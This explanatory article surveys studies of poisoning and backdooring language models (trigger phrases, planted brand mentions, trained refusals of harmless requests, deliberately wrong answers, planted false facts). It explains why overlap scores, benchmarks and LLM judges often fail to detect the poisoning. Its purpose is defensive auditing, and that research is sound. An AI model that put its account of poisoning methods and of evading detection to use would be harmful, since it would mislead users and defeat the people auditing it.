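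The length figure is roughly the average share of the poisoned models' answers that had at least ten words. The clean models' average was 91.6 percent, so the share barely changed. But this measure counts a ten-word answer and a 500-word answer the same, so it wouldn't change if a poisoned model doubled the length of every long answer. Dong and colleagues say they included length only to confirm that the attack didn't simply suppress the output.

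Their counts of unusable answers are another reason for caution about fluency scores. These answers became rarer in all five poisoned models. In ChatGLM-6B, perplexity more than tripled but unusable answers fell from 6.9 to 1.7 percent, so an auditor who looked only for broken output would have preferred the poisoned model.

### When overlap scores collapse

A trigger can cause a much larger fall in overlap than any in these five models. Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at every task whenever the prompt contained a chosen phrase. They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on 756 tasks, adding poisoned examples whose response was only the trigger phrase or a random token. They then put the phrase into test prompts from 119 other tasks.

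On prompts asking the model to rewrite a question, the poisoned model's ROUGE-L score dropped by almost 70 points. Training on the repeated phrase lowered scores across all the tasks by 39.3 points on average, compared with 20.0 for random tokens. The poisoned model often didn't repeat the phrase, and instead returned a single character or nothing. Its outputs averaged 2.0 characters, while the clean model's averaged 27.3 and the reference answers averaged 28.3.

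An answer of one or two characters shares almost no words with a reference, so any overlap score will be very low. The poisoned model's score dropped this way only when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, it scored 47.4 and the clean model scored 46.24. If one test prompt in 1,000 had contained the trigger, the poisoned model's average would have fallen by only about 0.04 points.

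Even an auditor who guesses the trigger needs a clean model for comparison. Wan and colleagues inserted the trigger phrase by replacing names in the prompts but left the reference answers unchanged. Some references no longer fitted their prompts, and the clean model's scores fell by 8.1 points. Without that figure, an auditor might treat a similar fall in a suspect model as proof of a trigger.

Some of the poisoned models did little worse than the clean one on this test. Wan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many training tasks they spread them across. With two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points. With 18, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs, and with 36, it ranged from 42.9 to 46.0. An auditor who knew the trigger phrase could therefore see a large drop in one model and nothing unusual in another trained the same way.

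The wording of the poisoned examples can also determine whether the scores fall. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) compares crude and careful versions of two attacks, one that makes a model mention McDonald's and one that makes it refuse harmless requests. In the crude version, the attacker inserts the same phrase into existing responses, or gives every prompt the same refusal. In the careful version, called AutoPoison, the attacker asks GPT-3.5-turbo to write a new response for each prompt.

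The experimenters fine-tuned Meta's OPT models on 52,000 examples, 1 to 10 percent of them poisoned. They scored the fine-tuned models' answers to Dolly prompts on perplexity, coherence and MAUVE. A separate model computed the perplexity. The coherence score measured how closely each answer's vector matched its prompt's. MAUVE compares the full set of answers with the full set of reference answers, and 1 is the closest match. The results for the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, were as follows.

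| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.55 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 10% brand mentions written for each prompt | 2.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 10% refusals written for each prompt | 2.88 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 10% stock refusals | 2.98 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Stock refusals lowered MAUVE sharply, probably because a set of nearly identical answers doesn't resemble the varied references. Refusals written for each prompt barely changed the score, although they are just as unhelpful. However, the two models may not have refused equally often. The experimenters counted only refusals that gave a reason, and the stock message gives none.

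Smaller changes in MAUVE were hard to interpret. With stock refusals in 5 percent of the training data, the model scored 0.84, slightly better than the clean model. Adding "at McDonald's" to 1 percent of the responses raised the score to 0.89, which was 0.08 above the clean model. Since so little poisoning can coincide with a gain that large, an auditor could not conclude much from a loss of the same size.

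The same scores could also differ between the training data and the finished model. The poisoned responses that mentioned McDonald's had a perplexity of 4.86, compared with 3.90 for the originals, and a MAUVE score of 0.80 instead of 1. But the largest model, trained on data that was 90% clean, had the same MAUVE score as its clean counterpart. An auditor who can read the training data may therefore find a difference that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

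### BLEU beside a matched clean model

Many attacks barely change a model's answers to ordinary prompts. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested an attack meant to make a model repeat questions that other people contributed to its training data. The attacker does not need to damage the model's answers to new questions.

They fine-tuned four models on 5,040 clean examples, with and without 100 poisoned ones. They repeated this for two datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of mathematics and coding problems, and for two versions of the attack. The attacker writes both sides of each poisoned exchange in the first version, but only the prompts in the second, where a chatbot supplies the responses. This gives 16 comparisons between a poisoned model and a clean one.

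| Model | Mathematics: clean BLEU | Change in the two versions | Mathematics and coding: clean BLEU | Change in the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4 | −2.9, 0.0 | 31.0 | −0.2, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | −0.9, −0.4 | 28.4 | +0.1, −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.1 | −2.3, −2.7 | 23.0 | −0.8, +0.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 34.6 | +0.1, −0.2 | 30.1 | −0.3, −0.2 |

Thirteen of the 16 differences are smaller than one point. The other three are falls of 2.3 to 2.9 points, all in Qwen models trained on the mathematics problems. The poison might have caused these falls, but the table doesn't show how much scores vary between clean training runs. The falls were also inconsistent, since Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.9 points under one version of the attack and none under the other.

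Other scores are inconclusive. For Qwen2.5-14B, the similarity in meaning between answers and references also fell, by 1.2 and 0.8 points out of 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest fall in BLEU, similarity rose by 0.1, so its answers may only have been worded differently.

Perplexity barely changed in any of the 16 comparisons. Furukawa and Oprea measured how well each model predicted the reference answers, whereas Dong and colleagues measured how predictable each model's own answers were. The first method can miss a change in what the model writes. An auditor comparing perplexity figures from two reports needs to know whether each was computed on reference answers or on the model's own.

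An auditor who had only the base model for comparison could have concluded that poisoning had not hurt Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score. On the mathematics problems, the base model scored 24.0, the poisoned model 32.5 and the clean fine-tuned model 35.4. The poisoned model therefore scored 8.5 points higher than the base model but 2.9 points lower than the matched clean model.

The scores also show that an auditor can't take a normal BLEU value from another experiment. All eight clean scores lie between 23 and 35, less than half the average of about 77 that Dong and colleagues report for their clean models. The tasks differ, and the scoring methods may too.

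### General benchmarks

Developers often test a finished model on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with standard scoring. A benchmark can reveal damage only if the model has some ability to lose. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* includes a test of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where the model had almost no ability to lose.

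The clean model answered 25.39 percent of the exam questions correctly, and guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. After fine-tuning on data with 10 percent poison, the four attacked models scored between 25.25 and 25.36 percent. Because all the models scored near chance, these results don't show whether poisoning would lower the score of a model that could answer the questions.

The same OPT models were also tested on MT-Bench, in which an LLM judge, here GPT-4, grades answers to conversational questions from 1 to 10. The clean model scored 2.03. The two models poisoned with AutoPoison, one to mention McDonald's and the other to refuse, both scored 2.14. The clean model's answers were already so poor that a refusal may have lost few points.

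A further test avoided this problem. The experimenters asked GPT-3.5-turbo to write ordinary answers, answers with the brand name and refusals to the MT-Bench questions, and had GPT-4 grade them. The ordinary answers averaged 8.07, those with the brand name 7.95 and the refusals 4.36. Even if every answer included the brand name, with no clean answers to dilute the effect, the average would fall by only 0.12 points, too little to reveal this kind of planted content.

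Benchmarks can be tested more fairly on more capable models. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and only 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all belonged to one target task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their responses included a chosen year, animal, place or name.

The attack needs no trigger word. The experimenters tried 16 versions on each model, varying the type of content, whether it was a fixed string or any member of a category, and whether it appeared once or five times per response. On average, the planted content appeared in 38.8 percent of answers to the poem task. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70 percent in their most vulnerable setting, and the other, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1 percent. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5 percent of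 answers.

They then compared each base model with a poisoned version on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage; and ARC-Challenge, a science test. All the poisoned versions had been trained to repeat one particular year. These are the average changes across the 12 models.

| Benchmark | Average change, in percentage points | Largest fall | Largest rise |
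|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The average absolute difference across all 36 comparisons was 1.0 point. The largest difference, 3.4 points, was an improvement, and nearly half of the scores went up. So no simple rule based on a drop in benchmark scores would identify these models as poisoned.

The version of Gemma-2-9B trained on the repeated year included it in 61.3 percent of its answers to the poem task, averaged across three samples of training data. At that rate, an auditor who requested five poems would see the year in at least two of them about 92 percent of the time. The trained model scored 0.1 points higher than the base model on MMLU, 0.4 higher on ARC-Challenge and 2.4 lower on HellaSwag, none of which involves writing a poem.

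Sun, Suri and colleagues compared the poisoned models with their base models, which weakens the experiment as a test of benchmarks. Some of the changes may come from ordinary fine-tuning, as in the ARC-Easy test by Souly and colleagues.

For three of the 12 models, the experimenters compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The attack's average success rate was 4.7 percent with full fine-tuning and about 44 percent with LoRA. Full fine-tuning also left eight of the nine benchmark scores slightly above the base model's, while LoRA raised five and lowered four.

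The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which could have changed the models' other abilities even without the poison, so the benchmarks may not have detected the stronger attack. Separating the two effects would require clean models trained with each method.

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

The poem attack affects one narrow task, so most benchmarks have little chance of detecting it. A general test should have a better chance if the false examples cover many kinds of request. Jiang (2026) ran such an experiment in *DistillGuard* to see whether a company could spoil unauthorized copies of its model by occasionally giving wrong answers.

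A larger model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 were in programming and 4,000 were open-ended requests. It then replaced its answers to a random 5, 15 or 30 percent of the prompts with plausible but deliberately wrong solutions. Jiang fine-tuned a copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each resulting dataset, and another copy on the original answers to the same prompts as a matched clean model.

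The MT-Bench score fell steadily as the share of corrupted answers grew, from 8.20 to 7.63 at 30 percent. The steady decline makes a chance result less likely. Mathematics and coding scores showed no such decline, staying within about 3 percent of the clean model's scores at every poison rate. The clean model scored 67.8 percent on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 91.5 percent on the coding test HumanEval+.

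The coding score even rose to 93.9 percent at the highest poison rate, which is about 154 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems instead of 150. Four extra problems are weak evidence of improvement, but an auditor who relied on this test would have approved a model trained on about 3,000 wrong answers.

Dilution can't explain this result, because the wrong answers were spread randomly across all three kinds of prompt. The smaller model had already learned to solve such problems before this fine-tuning, and the false examples may not have been enough to displace those skills. So scores on multiple-choice and problem-solving tests can stay steady even when a large share of the fine-tuning data is wrong.

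The fall in the MT-Bench score is harder to explain. Jiang attributes it to less fluent and less well-structured conversation, but the judge gave a single grade for overall quality, so less accurate answers could also have lowered the score. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which the tested copies were made, and it may have missed some mistakes that both it and the copies tended to make.

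MT-Bench contains only 80 questions, so a fall of 0.57 points could mean that every answer became slightly worse, or that six or seven answers lost seven points each while the rest stayed the same. An auditor would need the individual grades to tell which happened.

Jiang's experiment also produced a much larger benchmark loss without any false answers in the training data. Jiang removed the larger model's written reasoning from one training set and left only its final answers. The copy trained on this set scored 31.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 67.8 percent for the clean model. Its coding score was unaffected. An auditor who treated a fall in the mathematics score as a sign of poisoning would wrongly flag this model and pass the one trained on 30 percent wrong answers.

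## Experiments that count factual errors

A factual error count rates an answer by whether its statements are true, regardless of wording. The dosage sentence makes three claims: the patient takes 5 mg, takes it twice a day and takes it with food. The answer with 50 mg gets one claim wrong and the safe paraphrase gets none wrong, so the count correctly rates the paraphrase as better. Scoring a whole model this way requires several choices, each of which can change the result.

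### Splitting answers into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a way to count errors in long answers. They tried it on three commercial models of the time: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose prompts that a source can settle. They asked each model for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages.
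2. Set aside the answers in which the model declines to respond.
3. Split each remaining answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A language model made the first split and people corrected it.
4. Check every claim against the source, here the English Wikipedia, and label it "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant".
5. Work out the supported share of each answer's claims, and average the shares.

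For $N$ answers, where answer $i$ makes $m_i$ claims and the source supports $s_i$ of them,

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{m_i}$$

InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent when it was asked about the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure, so two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same prompts.

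A claim without support may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled "not supported", and a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. Another seven looked wrong only when the researchers read the whole page, often because it left out something it should have mentioned if true. Five were matters of opinion, and three were the checkers' own mistakes. An auditor can separate these cases with the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unverifiable". A planted wrong date would then count as contradicted, while a planted award that nobody has recorded would count as unverifiable, along with many harmless details.

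The human checks cost about $4 per answer. Min and colleagues also built an automated version, which finds relevant passages and has a language model check each claim against them. Its estimates came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. The team used it on 6,500 answers that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps its two central steps, extracting claims and validating them. It also keeps three assumptions: that whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is awkward in an audit because stating ten times the correct dose of a drug counts the same as getting a middle name wrong.

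In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used claim-level labels more narrowly, having people judge only whether each answer asserted one particular falsehood. This takes much less work than checking every claim, but it requires knowing which falsehood to look for.

### What to divide by

Even when every claim's label is settled, the score depends on which claims the total includes. Min and colleagues included irrelevant claims, and about 15 percent of PerplexityAI's output was irrelevant text copied from search results. Leaving those claims out would raise its score from 71.5 to about 85 percent.

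The denominator matters most when poisoning changes the length of the answers. Suppose an auditor checks 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 30 | 6 |
| False claims in 100 answers | 150 | 60 |
| False share of all claims | 5% | 10% |
| False claims per answer | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 79% | 47% |

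The last row assumes that errors occur independently. Poisoning doubles the error rate per claim but lowers the rate per answer by 60 percent, because the poisoned model makes fewer claims in each answer.

Dividing by claims is fairer here, but it can also mislead. In all three models that Min and colleagues tested, claims near the end of an answer were less accurate than those near the beginning. Suppose the clean model gets 2 percent of its first six claims wrong and 5.75 percent of the other 24, which gives the overall rate of 5 percent. A poisoned model that stops after six claims and gets 4 percent of them wrong would have a lower overall error rate than the clean model, although its error rate on the first six claims is twice as high. An auditor can avoid this by asking both models for answers of the same length, or by comparing only claims about the same points.

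The score ignores prompts that a model refuses to answer, so a model that learned to refuse difficult questions could improve its score without getting more facts right. ChatGPT refused 14 percent of the biography prompts, and InstructGPT refused less than 1 percent.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so auditors may use an LLM judge. When few claims are false, the true claims that the judge wrongly flags can outnumber the false ones it catches. Suppose the judge flags 90 percent of false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95 percent of true ones (its specificity). If 2 percent of a clean model's claims are false, the judge correctly flags 1.8 percent of all claims and wrongly flags another 4.9 percent, so the auditor sees an error rate of 6.7 percent instead of 2 percent.

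If 4 percent of the poisoned model's claims are false, the same calculation gives a reported error rate of 8.4 percent. The number of errors has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by only a quarter because nearly three-quarters of the claims that the judge flagged in the clean model are true.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship. If $\theta$ is the true error rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity and $p$ the rate at which the judge flags claims, then

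$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The equation on the right is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978. For the clean model, it corrects 6.7 percent to 0.017/0.85, or 2 percent. To compare two models, the auditor can just divide the observed gap of 1.7 points by 0.85 to get the true gap of 2 points.

The auditor has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a human-labeled calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using these estimates to correct the judge's results and reporting a confidence interval. It also proposes a way to divide the labeling effort to make the interval narrower.

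*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that classified pairs of comments on scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. On 164 calibration pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its estimated specificity was therefore 96.8 percent, but three mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false-flag rate anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent. That range would be far too wide for an auditor to tell a 2 percent error rate from a 4 percent one. When errors are rare, the calibration set needs many true claims as well as enough false ones.

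According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable if the judge is little better than chance. With a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 50 percent, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. This may not hold for a poisoned model, because an attacker can choose plausible falsehoods that the judge is more likely to miss. Suppose half of the poisoned model's errors are planted claims and the judge catches only 40 percent of those. It would flag 7.4 percent of all claims, and the corrected error rate would be 2.8 percent instead of the true 4 percent.

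*Bias and Uncertainty* also describes PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the human-measured error rate in the calibration set, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full test set and on the calibration set. The auditor chooses the weight $\lambda$ to reduce random variation in the estimate. For example, if people find errors in 3 percent of 500 calibration claims, and the judge flags 7.5 percent of those 500 claims and 8.4 percent of the full test set, then $\lambda = 0.4$ gives an estimate of about 3.4 percent. This method needs human labels for each model under test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one calibration for several models if the judge's error rates stay the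 same.

Hillel and colleagues found that their GPT-4o judge agreed with human reviewers on every answer they checked in the final evaluation, including 20 from each of the larger experiments. A check this small gives limited assurance, because 20 correct judgments out of 20 are still compatible with an error rate as high as 14 percent.

### From one altered fact to a whole subject

In *PoisonGPT*, an early demonstration from 2023, Huynh and Hardouin planted a single false fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model. They edited its weights with a technique called ROME, rather than fine-tuning it, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent.

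ToxiGen has nothing to do with moon landings, so the result is weak evidence about how better-chosen tests would perform. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting a tool for tracing where models come from, and a report in the AI Incident Database described the project as a promotional stunt. Hillel and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a broader benchmark. When they placed false claims directly in the preference data, their model repeated the claims in 93 percent of open-ended answers, while its score on TinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU, fell from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

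In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) corrupted a model's answers on a whole subject. They collected true and false claims about climate change, wrote a question for each with the help of GPT-4-Turbo, and fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on the false ones. GPT-4-Turbo then classified each answer to the test questions as matching the reference claim, contradicting it, or giving different but compatible information.

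| Measure | True reference claims: before → after | False reference claims: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradict the reference | 6.4% → 41.6% | 63.5% → 46.6% |
| Answers that match the reference | 59.7% → 31.4% | 10.8% → 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.42 → 0.25 | 0.43 → 0.30 |
| Truth ratio | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.16 → 0.22 |
| Average tokens per answer | 159 → 20 | 162 → 16 |

The model contradicted true claims more than six times as often after poisoning. Its ROUGE-L score against true references also fell, but an auditor could not infer false content from that drop alone. The score fell nearly as much against false references, even though the model agreed with them more than three times as often as before.

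Shorter answers probably explain much of that fall. Fore and colleagues used the recall version of ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference an answer reproduces. Answers shrank from about 160 tokens toward the length of the references, which averaged 25 to 30, and the averages in the table are even lower. An answer of 20 tokens has far less room for the reference's words than one of 160.

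A later stage of the experiment supports this explanation. Fore and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model again, this time on true claims. Its answers then matched the true references 59.2 percent of the time, the same rate as the original model's, but they still averaged 22 tokens and scored only 0.31 on ROUGE-L.

The truth ratio compares the probability that the model gives to a paraphrase of the true answer with the average for five altered versions that contradict it. A higher ratio means the model gives relatively more probability to the true answer. The ratio barely moved despite the change, perhaps because the altered versions didn't resemble the claims in the poisoned data.

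Some of the errors were combative answers that most users would notice, such as "Global warming is a hoax" in reply to a question about whether people cause climate change. Other false answers looked useful. Asked how melting ice had affected sea levels, the model replied that they had risen by only 4.2 millimeters since 1993, when the true figure was almost four inches. An error count includes both answers as contradictions, but Fore and colleagues consider the plausible one more dangerous because users are less likely to spot it.

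Outside climate change, the model mostly answered normally. On a set of general-knowledge questions, contradictions rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 35 on climate questions, and matches fell by 6.8 points. Fore and colleagues describe this as essentially no decline, though performance did drop slightly.

AlignScore, a factuality score that uses a smaller language model to rate how well an answer agrees with a reference, gave a false alarm on the same questions. It fell by 0.26 on average, largely because of style. When asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, the original model wrote a paragraph about the monument and scored 0.85, while the poisoned model answered that the tower is in Paris, France, and scored 0.01.

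Fore and colleagues compared the poisoned model with its base model. They had no clean model fine-tuned on true claims in the same short style, so their results can't show how many of the new errors would have appeared without the poisoning.

### How errors grow with the share of false text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied how much of the training text was false. They continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on many restatements of 52 facts. Each restatement gave either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal.

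When 10 percent of the restatements were false, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the restatements were false, and to more than 55 percent in every model when at least 90 percent were. The paper's abstract reports a rate above 55 percent for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, which overstates the result at 50 percent.

Throughout, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers were ambiguous, matching neither the right answer nor the planted one. The error rate depends heavily on how the auditor counts them. In the 3-billion-parameter model at 10 percent poison, 64 percent of answers were correct, 8 percent were planted and 28 percent were ambiguous. The error rate is 8 percent if only planted answers count as errors, 11 percent if the auditor discards the ambiguous answers, and 36 percent if the ambiguous answers count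 as errors too.

The form of the question also mattered. One poisoned model called a hockey puck a "ball" in reply to both a direct question and a true-or-false question. When the prompt asked for a strict format, such as yes or no, the model often produced malformed text that was hard to score as right or wrong.

A model can make further false claims to justify a false answer. Early in training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave helium's atomic number as 4 and explained that helium has four protons, when it has two. Counting false claims would give two errors here, the planted answer and the explanation the model produced to justify it. Later in training, the model still gave the planted answers, but its explanations broke down into repeated phrases.

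General benchmarks gave mixed results. HellaSwag scores fell sharply after training on false statements, but only modestly after further training without them. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, stayed mostly stable, and the 7-billion-parameter models even improved at formal logic. The training data was unusual in containing only restatements of the same facts, so false text mixed into an ordinary dataset might lower HellaSwag scores less.

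### Wrong answers and wrong decisions

All of these counts are based on a model's answers to factual questions. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether those answers predict how the model behaves when a decision depends on the fact. They trained eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements per target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The matched clean models were trained on text with true statements in the same places.

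They first compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and false capitals as completions of simple sentences. Then they used the model's answers to play a guessing game:

1. A program lays out eight city cards, including the true capital, the planted one and six others.
2. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the capital is one of four named cities.
3. Every card has its own pattern of seven correct answers. The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's replies.

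The program follows the same rule every time, so only the model's answers can change the choice. The training text included no examples of the game. These are averages over five training runs per model, with the clean model's result before the arrow:

| Model | Direct test: planted capital preferred | Game: planted capital picked | Game: true capital picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
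| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests, but picks of that capital in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because any two cards' patterns differ in four places, which lets the program correct one wrong reply. A gap remains even without this correction. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favored the false capital's side 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for clean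 models.

Counting only the planted false answer would understate the damage. Gemma picked the true capital 26.4 points less often, but the planted false capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points. The rest went to other cities, because a mixture of true and false replies can point to a third city.

Some decisions also changed when the direct test showed nothing wrong. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (a case is one country in one training run). Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the planted one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the next size up. Between two clean models, the same cases produced an average of only 3 such switches at the smallest size and 1.5 at the next.

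The strength of the preference helps explain this. In the smallest model, the true capital's advantage in the cases that passed shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token, which was just enough to pass. The samples are small, and Tian and Rizoiu can't tell how much the direct test's result improves predictions of the game's outcome.

The wording of a direct question can also affect whether an auditor finds an error. In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B assigned all 12 planted capitals a higher probability than the correct ones. When the experimenters asked it to name the city and accepted only an exact match, they counted one false answer. They counted six when they also accepted full sentences, and 11 when they asked for a sentence instead.

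Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a poisoned model by training it on the true capitals. In their main repair experiment, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons. But in the game, it picked the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4 percent, so that training alone doesn't explain the failure.

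This result may not generalize. When the original poisoned data included true statements alongside the false ones, the repaired model still picked correctly 82.7 percent of the time. In tests with Llama and Gemma, extra training worsened the clean models' performance too.

### A false story without its number

Real misinformation usually contains more than one changed fact. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

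Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76 percent of the training text. The model is Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix. For other copies of the model, they replaced the passages with corrected versions or neutral text. They trained each version three times and tested each run with 12 prompts, ten of which didn't mention arson.

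The false claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The count for the false posts varied across the three runs (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers), but neither comparison group had more than one such answer in any run. Two people who didn't know which model had written each answer agreed in every case on whether it contained the claim.

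Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the number 183. In others, the number of arrests was 13 or 133. An auditor who searched the answers for 183, the number in the posts, would have missed more than half of those that repeated the false story.

Another experiment varied the number and the wording separately, with 12 answers per version. When the passages described arson arrests, 7 answers falsely claimed arrests if the passages gave the correct count of 24, and 8 did if they gave 183. When the passages gave 183 but described the legal charges accurately, no answers claimed arrests, though 5 included the number. A checker therefore needs to verify the relationship a claim describes, as well as its names and figures.

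The false figure of 183 also became less common during training, but decisions based on the replies did not become safer. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people had faced charges, then applied a fixed rule that checked whether the figure in each reply exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. Between two points in training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many of the replies had changed to 133, which is still above both limits.

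Counting wrong figures would have suggested the wrong cause. The models gave an incorrect number of people charged in 17 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 18 of 36 after the corrected posts and 2 of 36 after neutral text. By this count, the models trained on the corrected posts looked no better than the poisoned ones, and the models trained on neutral text looked best because they rarely discussed charges at all.

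### Errors that truthful training also causes

The corrected posts show how easily an auditor can blame poison for the effects of ordinary training. Tian and Rizoiu measured this on MMLU with Qwen3.5-9B. They trained one copy on text that gave Beijing as the capital of Spain and a matched clean copy on text that gave Madrid. The change from the base model splits into two parts:

$$\text{poisoned} - \text{base} = (\text{clean} - \text{base}) + (\text{poisoned} - \text{clean})$$

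The poisoned model scored 4.39 points below the base model, but the model trained on Madrid lost nearly as much. The poisoned model scored only 0.31 points below the Madrid model, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 0.86 to a gain of 0.24, so this difference could easily be chance.

In another pair of models, one was trained on text that placed the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and the other on text that placed it on the correct side. The base model answered 106 of MMLU's 135 anatomy questions correctly, the model trained on false anatomy answered 85, and the model trained on correct anatomy answered 84. The similar scores of the two trained models suggest that the false anatomy did not cause the 21-question drop.

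MMLU was also poorly suited to detecting the planted error. Six of its 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and only two are about its location. The poisoned model answered both correctly, even though it preferred the false location in all 12 of the experimenters' direct tests.

Comparing a poisoned model with its base model can also hide damage. When Tian and Rizoiu placed five worked examples before each question, the base model scored 72.07 percent and the poisoned model 72.08 percent. The clean model scored 73.24 percent, so training on false data had prevented a small gain.

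Comparing a poisoned model with a single matched clean model can also mislead. In one of two further training runs on the capitals, the clean model's score dropped to 61.1 percent, and the poisoned model scored more than 10 points higher. Truthful training can make a model useless for a particular task. After one such run, Llama-3.1-8B still gave all 12 capitals correctly, but it repeated the same irrelevant passage in reply to all 768 prompts that asked it to make a choice.

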